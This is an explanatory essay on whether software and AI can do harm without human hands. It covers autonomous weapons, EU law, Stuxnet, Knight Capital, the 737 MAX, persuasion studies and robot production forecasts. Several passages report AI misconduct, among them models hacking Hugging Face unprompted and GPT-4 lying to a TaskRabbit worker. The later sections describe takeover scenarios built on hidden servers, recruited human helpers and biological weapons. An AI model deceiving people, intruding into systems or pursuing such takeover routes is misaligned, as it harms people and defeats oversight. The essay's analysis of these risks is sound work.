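An autonomous weapon has to find a target and strike it, and a human shape helps with neither. A small aircraft can fly over walls and ditches and see a wide area from above. It costs less than a machine with legs and hands, and an army can afford to lose it. Most of these weapons therefore look like drones or missiles.

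The software can be simple as well. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar transmitter it detects, with no further decision by a person. On a broad definition, even a landmine is an autonomous weapon. But not all drones are autonomous. Many have a pilot on the ground, and some steer themselves only for the last part of the flight, after a person has picked the target. Radio jamming gives armies a reason to automate more, because a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need a link to a pilot.

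The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty on autonomous weapons that would ban those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. Campaigners argue that a machine should not decide who dies and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes. They also worry about AI that recommends targets to human officers. Some roboticists disagree, including Ronald Arkin, who has argued that machines might obey the laws of war more reliably than frightened or angry soldiers. The experiments with household robots give reason to doubt that a model that can state a rule will also follow it, though they didn't test weapons.

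Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under a widely backed proposal, governments would have negotiated a protocol by 2028.

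*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the text became weaker. By Thursday evening, delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". The proposed protocol later became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still mentioned negotiations and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 both were gone, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

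JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a group of experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be legally binding. Tegmark called this "an empty agreement".

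Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. Governments did this for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, so this route may produce stronger rules that do not bind some of the most important armies.

### European law on robots and AI

European law now treats software and moving machinery as separate subjects, after an early attempt to treat intelligent robots as a single subject. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Čapek's robots. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution covered robots that had at least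 minor physical support and could adapt their behaviour, so it would not have applied to a chatbot.

The resolution was only a request and did not create this status. In 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter that the idea was based on an overestimate of robots and a picture of them distorted by science fiction. They also feared that it would let manufacturers escape liability. In the Williams case, a court had already held a manufacturer liable without treating the robot as a person. The Commission did not take up the proposal, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

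The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems with or without bodies. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". This definition includes a program that ranks job applicants and the model that runs a humanoid robot, but not a welding arm that repeats a stored path.

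The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers a welding arm. Its basic definition of machinery requires linked parts, at least one of which moves, and a drive system that does not rely directly on human or animal effort. A machine does not have to be intelligent to meet this definition, although the regulation has special requirements for safety components that use machine learning. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. A humanoid robot run by a learned model can fall under both this regulation and the EU's AI Act, because it has moving parts and its software infers what to do.

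The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, so neither covers autonomous weapons. Governments that want specific rules for these weapons have to agree on them elsewhere, either at the UN talks in Geneva or in a separate treaty.

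## Whether software can do harm without a person carrying it out

Many programs send commands directly to machines, banks and stock exchanges, although European law separates software from machinery. This is relevant to the sceptics' claim that a program without a body can do harm only through people. "Only through people" can mean at least three things, some much easier to defend than others.

### What "only through people" can mean

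Taken literally, the claim that software needs a person to carry out harm means that someone must physically act on a program's output before any damage occurs, for example by mixing chemicals or firing a weapon. A single case in which a program's output caused damage without anyone acting in between would refute it.

On the consent reading, somebody must knowingly cooperate with the harm. This is the more comforting claim, because people who understand what they are helping with can refuse. An accident would refute it, and so would a case in which the people who helped did not understand what they were doing. A program that a saboteur writes and releases would not refute it, because the saboteur knows what the program is for.

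The weakest reading, the origin reading, requires only that a person once built, connected or started the system. This is true of every machine, since even a program written by another program descends from one that people wrote. It is also true of a landmine that kills a farmer 40 years after a war, so meeting this requirement offers little protection. The origin reading still helps in working out who is responsible, and it is a reminder that people can choose not to build or connect a system.

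Kapoor and Narayanan hold that people must grant an AI its power, and they also expect people to supervise whatever they have connected. This makes their view stronger than a claim only about where the power comes from. Supervision helps only if someone notices the problem and can act in time.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented cases of software doing harm without a person carrying it out involve ordinary programs, not AI. An American and Israeli operation used a malicious program called Stuxnet against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas inside thin aluminium rotors, and frequency converters set the speed of the motors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the program took over the equipment that controlled the converters. In one attack it raised the motors'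 frequency from about 1,064 hertz towards 1,410 over 15 minutes. At 1,410 hertz the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, about the most that the metal can stand. Stress in a rotor grows with the square of its speed, so it would be about 76 per cent higher than at 1,064 hertz. The program also turned off the warnings that would have alerted operators to the change.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could well be the cause, but they could not prove it. Centrifuges of this type broke often anyway, at up to ten per cent a year, and a badly made batch was another possible explanation. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the kinds of converter that Stuxnet attacked. Later writers are more confident, and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* gives an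 estimate of a thousand centrifuges destroyed. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. His admission is enough to show that software can do harm without a person carrying it out.

People did help the program get in. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the code inside, probably on a removable drive. Albright and colleagues suggested that the plant's own staff might have done this unknowingly. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, had played "a crucial role" in releasing the program in 2007, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The newspaper also said that neither van Sabben nor the Dutch intelligence service knew what kind of virus it was, according to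 Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024).

Once Stuxnet was inside, nobody had to carry out its commands, which counts against the view that software needs human hands to do harm. It does not refute the view that software needs human consent, because the people who ordered the attack wanted the centrifuges to break. But if the reports about van Sabben are right, the person who made the crucial delivery did not have to know what it was for.

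### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong.

Knight had written new code for the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned the old function on, so orders with that setting started it again on that server. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program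 without testing the result, so the function now kept trading after an order was complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see an enormous position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, and Knight had no procedure for halting the software if it malfunctioned. Orders kept going out while its technicians looked for the cause.

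No person placed those trades or wanted them, so the case counts against both the consent reading and the hands reading. The harm was financial. In the textbook sense of "actuator", a program acts when it sends an order, even though it moves nothing. Trades transfer money only because people and courts treat them as binding, as a defender of the hands reading could object, but Knight was bound by these trades without anyone having to approve them.

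### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The aircraft's MCAS software responded by lowering the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots kept raising it until they could no longer fully correct it, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

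The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the electrical power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew lacked information that could have saved them. The Ethiopian pilots apparently did use the switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling back hard on the controls. Flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then lowered the nose again.

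Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with a fault like this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but left out the other effects of a failed sensor. In the real flights, the control column shook and warnings about speed and altitude appeared at the same time. None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Shepardson (2020), in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, quotes the House report's finding that Boeing had concealed "the very existence of MCAS" from pilots.

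The pilots in these crashes spent their last minutes fighting the software, not carrying out its instructions. This is the clearest case against both the hands reading and the consent reading, and the one with the worst consequences. The origin reading survives and is of some use here. The House committee blamed design flaws, mistaken assumptions and bad management at Boeing, and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than treating the software as a culprit.

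### From accidents to AI

All three programs were simple. MCAS compared a sensor reading with a threshold, Knight's software repeated an instruction, and Stuxnet followed a timetable. A sceptic can fairly reply that an accident ends once someone works out how to switch the software off. Knight's software did not look for another way to trade after technicians disconnected it. People who worry about misaligned AI are instead concerned about a system that pursues a goal and finds ways around obstacles, including people who want to stop it.

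Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face during testing, although nobody had told them to. The models gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The consent reading fails for AI as well as for ordinary software, since nobody at either company chose this outcome. The incident also goes beyond what Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction suggests, because Hugging Face had never granted the models any power over its systems. It is weaker evidence about physical damage, since it harmed no person or machine. Stuxnet shows that an intruder in the right computer can break equipment, and the July incident shows that an AI can become an intruder without being instructed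 to, but neither is an example of an AI doing both.

### People who are persuaded

A program that cannot control any machinery may still get a person to act for it. The most direct way is to change that person's mind. Two large experiments from 2026 measured how well AI does this, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the current version of the study that compared AI with debate champions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted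 about something unrelated.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. After 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, their average rose to 9.7, but the increase could have been due to chance.

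The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with how much of the partner's writing was wrong.

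The final experiment measured action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, making the AI more than three times as effective. The June version of the study had put the figure at nearly three times. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and after four and a half months its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable.

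In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion of people who had not agreed to a debate. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some users' chatbots to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

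Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which on that measure could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. Only a third of the users had encountered it after five weeks, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the users never saw any mention of basic income from a chatbot instructed to bring it up.

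Both studies found that AI is very persuasive once somebody is willing to discuss a subject with it, and Velez and colleagues showed that this seldom happens by itself. That is more reassuring about elections than about a misaligned AI, because both studies measured average effects. A campaign has to move thousands of voters, but an AI trying to get a parcel taken into a laboratory would need to persuade only one person. As an illustration, if one user in 100,000 would agree, a chatbot with 100 million users would have about 1,000 candidates. However, the AI would have to approach many people who would refuse, and any of them might report it. Neither experiment asked anyone to do something harmful, so they don't show how many people would agree.

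In some lawsuits over chatbots, the person who acted was also the person harmed. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a role-playing chatbot, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California over his death, and OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused it.

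The claims in a lawsuit are unproven, and a settlement does not establish what caused the death. Suicide usually has several causes, so a chatbot's contribution is hard to isolate. Still, if the families are right, a program that could only produce text contributed to a death without any plan to do so. The hands reading is true of such a case, but it offers no comfort, because the person who took the last step was a distressed child.

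### People who are paid

A program doesn't need to persuade someone who will do the job for money. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a safety test in which the model got a worker from the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. Researchers helped the model carry out the steps, so it did not hire the worker entirely by itself, but the worker did not know who the customer was.

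In 2025 Anthropic and a partner, Andon Labs, tried a more open arrangement, in which the workers knew they were working for an AI. Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs staff to fill the shelves. Claude lost money, and at one point it said it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By February 2026 a website called RentAHuman was inviting AI agents to book people for errands.

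These jobs were trivial and hurt no one. They matter because a paid worker normally knows the task but not its purpose, and so could unwittingly serve a harmful plan, as the Future of Life Institute argues. Criminals and intelligence services already use people this way, as the reports about van Sabben suggest. An AI would face the same difficulties they do. Suppliers of dangerous materials check their customers, banks ask where money comes from, and a suspicious worker can call the police.

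### People who approve a recommendation

In the military cases, the person in the chain has the authority to refuse and a duty to check. Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza, only produces information for people to act on, so it is not an autonomous weapon. An intelligence officer who had used it told the Associated Press that it gives a person a score between 0 and 100 for how likely they are to be a militant (Kellman and Bahr). A second system, Gospel, suggests targets for strikes. The Israeli military says that its analysts, together with senior officers, examine the targets independently and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians.

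In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds checking each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The military disputed the magazine's account. If the officer was right, a person still made every decision but based it mostly on Lavender's score.

Maven, an American system supplied by Palantir, raises the same problem. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Almost every important detail of Maven's part in the attack is disputed or unpublished.

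Reported death tolls vary. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that an American airstrike killed them and was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports count at least 123 children killed. In September the American military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

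The role of AI is even less clear. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but he was not reporting the findings of an inquiry. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The military began an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the results were still unreleased, and they remained so in late October.

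Some headlines overstate the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the unpublished review of the strike. The officials listed too much reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures and staffing cuts. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed AI or any other cause.

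If the pictures were out of date, a human check might not have helped much, because an officer who compared the recommendation with the same pictures would have been misled in the same way. To be a safeguard, a reviewer needs time and an independent source of information. *Newsweek* reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so each may have had longer than 86 seconds per target, but that pace leaves little time to find a newer photograph. The military has responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence.

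### The cases compared

The table lists the person who was closest to the harm in each case, or best placed to prevent it.

| Case | Last machine step | Person involved | What they knew | Could they have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Changed the speed of motors | Whoever brought the code in | Reportedly not what it was | Yes, but they had no reason to |
| Knight Capital | Sent orders to exchanges | Staff watching the account | That something was wrong, but not what | No, the orders needed no approval |
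| Boeing 737 MAX | Moved the stabiliser | The pilots | Nothing about MCAS before the first crash | They resisted, and had switches that could cut the power |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Gained access to data | OpenAI's testers | That a test was running | Only by not running the test |
| Charity donations | Displayed text | The donors | What the money was for | Yes |
| Hidden political persuasion | Displayed text | The chatbot's users | Not that it had instructions to persuade them | They could disagree, but not opt out |
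| Lawsuits over suicide | Displayed text | The young people who died | That they were using a chatbot | In dispute |
| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | Sent messages | A paid worker | The task, but not the customer | Yes |
| Claude's shop | Sent requests | Andon Labs staff | That an AI was in charge | Yes |
| Lavender | Gave a person a score | Analysts and commanders | The score, and whatever they checked | Yes, if they had time to check |
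| Minab school strike | Recommended the target, according to Bloomberg | Whoever approved the strike | Unpublished | Presumably, if a person decided |

A person's ability to refuse is a poor guide to how safe a system was. Most of these people could have refused or intervened, at least on paper, but only the donors and the Andon Labs staff clearly knew enough to make a proper choice. A right to refuse is of little use to people who can't see what there is to object to. Some of the cases where people knew less were also harmless, so the table does not show that knowledge keeps people safe.

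### An AI that only answers questions

The least connected kind of AI only answers questions. Bostrom calls such a system an oracle. It has a keyboard and a screen, but no network, no machinery and no way to start a conversation. By design, it can affect the world, and therefore do harm, only if somebody reads an answer and acts on it.

The consent reading still fails, because the person acting on an answer may not understand it. An engineer might ask for a program to control a pump, test it briefly and install it. A chemist might ask how to make a better solvent and follow the instructions. If the answer contained a mistake or something deliberately harmful, they would carry it out in good faith. The more a system knows that its users don't, the harder its answers are for them to check, and people would consult a superintelligence about things they could not work out for themselves. A user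 may also understand the answer and intend harm, for example when asking for help with a weapon, in which case the system would be doing what the user wanted.

The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could use only text, so the persuasion experiments give some idea of how persuasive text alone can be. They also suggest two precautions. Limiting a system to short, slow answers would remove some of its persuasive advantage, although the AI restricted in this way was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A system that could not raise subjects itself would have fewer opportunities to persuade, as the chatbots in Velez and colleagues' study did. But this would do little for a user who asks about a subject on which the system would try to influence them.

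People would also have to keep the system disconnected. Yudkowsky tried to show how difficult that might be by playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers, who were supposed to refuse to let it out. He won the first two games, in 2002, and one of three later ones. He has kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge why the volunteers gave in, and five games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence about a real system. Convenience is a more ordinary reason to connect the system. Someone who copies its code into another computer every day will eventually want to link the two with a cable. Even without a connection, a person can carry software in or out, as apparently happened at Natanz, where one person with a removable drive was enough to infect computers that were not on the internet.

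## Whether an AI would need robots to do without people

A program can do harm more easily than it can keep running without human help. Stuxnet broke centrifuges without anyone carrying out its commands, but it ran on computers that people powered and repaired. An AI would need another way to get that work done before it could do without people.

### What keeps an AI running

An AI runs on chips in data centres. The chips need constant electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they need fans and pumps to cool them. Technicians replace the parts that fail, while other people run the power stations, deliver fuel and repair power lines after storms. If these people disappeared, most data centres would probably stop working within days or weeks, although one beside a hydroelectric dam might last longer.

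Even with a perfect power supply, a data centre would wear out. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, writes that to replace and add chips, an AI would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and put up new buildings and power stations. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human being suddenly died. Present systems are very far from this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees.

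An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would therefore destroy itself as well.

### What the dependence protects against

Some people conclude that humanity is safe from extinction by AI until robots can run an industrial economy, and that robots are therefore the thing to watch. Even *AI 2027*, a very pessimistic scenario, includes part of this reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, says that a misaligned AI could act against humans once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

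An AI's dependence on human workers restrains it only if it needs to keep running and understands what it depends on. An AI with a goal it could complete in a week, or one that misjudged how long its power supply would last, might still wipe out the people who keep it running. The dependence also does little to prevent smaller catastrophes, since an attack that killed a million people would leave most data centres running.

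Cotra thinks the opposite, that an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. The computer Colossus does this on film by threatening cities. Workers could stop such an AI if they all refused to help it, but a technician who changes a fan may not know what the computer beside it is doing. Shutting down the power grid to stop the AI would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

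### Human allies and hidden servers

Holden Karnofsky worked out this second possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). His argument doesn't require superintelligence. He supposes that training the first AI with roughly human abilities takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. With the same number of operations, the computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about six per cent of the world's working-age population.

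In Karnofsky's main scenario, most of the AIs behave well for a long time, and companies and armies give them more and more to do. He compares them to a population that avoids doomed, isolated revolts and waits until it can win. Meanwhile, they need computers to run on that nobody can switch off. They might recruit human allies with money, promises or threats, and have them rent servers and buy property. The authorities would find this "headquarters" hard to spot because people would officially own it. Robots come later, from factories at the headquarters or from human manufacturers who do not know that their products contain a back door.

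Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AIs would coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons to other essays. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, which also sets aside the objection that AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. The headquarters would still depend on people, because it would have to buy chips, and probably electricity, from outside. Karnofsky describes a way for AIs to gain power without robots of their own, but to outlast humanity they would still need machines to do the physical work.

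The plan also becomes easier as it needs fewer people, since an AI could hardly recruit tens of millions in secret. Cotra points out that once a few thousand or a few hundred helpers would be enough, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. So far, the evidence that AI can pay or deceive people comes from errands and donations, which are much smaller tasks than staffing a hidden factory.

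### Forecasts of a robot economy

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how an AI might escape this dependence. In mid-2028 a misaligned superintelligence has the trust of the American government. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and gives human workers detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories are used to build more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month, and on their own they would double in size in about a year. The AI waits until mid-2030, when it no longer needs anyone, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

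The research group Forethought described a similar progression in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the work and build more robots, and eventually tiny machines may reproduce much faster than factories can.

*AI 2027* supports its doubling time with the observation that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is suggestive, but a car factory doesn't make car factories, and it buys its steel and electronics elsewhere. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes the suppliers. He uses American government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes machines do all the work. If nearly all output went into building more machines, he calculates, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction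 delays included. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them.

The calculation begins with an AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Growth would also start slowly, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. He expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years.

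Sceptics reply that building factories and satisfying regulations take time, an objection that Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* acknowledges. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly production could grow. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is practically unlimited from the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

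*AI 2027* has production reaching 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, two years earlier than in Denain and Rivière's estimate. The comparison is not quite fair, because Denain and Rivière assume that human managers run the expansion, and they count humanoids separately from other robots. That separation matters because the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. Still, the scenario looks very fast even by the standards of wartime production, the comparison used in *AI 2027*. During the Second World War, American production of synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, with government funding.

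The scenario's dates have also slipped. It has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave Kokotajlo's median for a comparable milestone as mid-2028, which was earlier than his median of late 2029 from three months before.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted humanoids for the first time and found that companies sold about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The count covers only autonomous machines, with or without legs, and excludes consumer and military models. Denain and Rivière, who count more broadly, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 that year. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots that year and had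 5 million in use, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026).

Production has grown quickly since then, but estimates of how quickly differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives another count, from the market research firm IDC, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest.

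| Who counted | Coverage | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | Over 40,000 |

The two highest figures come from Chinese industry groups, which have an interest in reporting large numbers. The research firms' figures are closer to one another, but even IDC's have been reported in more than one form. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a much lower Chinese share than Koetsier's headline. One share may be based on where the robots went and the other on who made them.

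Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments for the whole of 2026 also vary. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 worldwide, according to Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026), while Reuters quotes a Bank of America estimate of 90,000. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000.

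Some humanoid robots are already cheap. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree. Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. If a $30,000 robot could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night.

Few humanoids can replace a worker yet. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing fewer than 100 per plant. Denain and Rivière likewise say that most humanoids can't do much useful work. Tao and Zhang describe an industry report that claims routine use on a large scale, but the federation's account deserves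 more weight because the federation has less reason to play down sales.

Other robots do better at some household and factory tasks. Binder notes that AI systems trained on recordings of teleoperated machines can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Keeping a power station running takes a much wider range of skills, including the ability to make unplanned repairs.

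### How many years of doubling

By a rough calculation, it would take until 2034 to build one humanoid robot for every hundred manual workers, even if output doubled every year. Denain and Rivière say that billions of people do physical work. If the number is 2 billion, one robot per hundred workers means 20 million robots. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to make 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If output then doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total built from 2026 on would reach 12.75 million by the end of 2033 and 25.55 million by the end of 2034.

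| Output doubles every | Total passes 20 million in | Humanoids made that year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2031 | 51.2 million |
| Year | 2034 | 12.8 million |
| Two years | 2040 | 6.4 million |

The starting figure makes little difference. If manufacturers made 100,000 humanoids in 2026, every date would be one doubling time earlier. Assuming a workforce of 1 billion would have the same effect. Wear also matters little while growth is fast, because most of the robots would be new. If robots lasted five years, only the slowest case would change, from 2040 to 2041.

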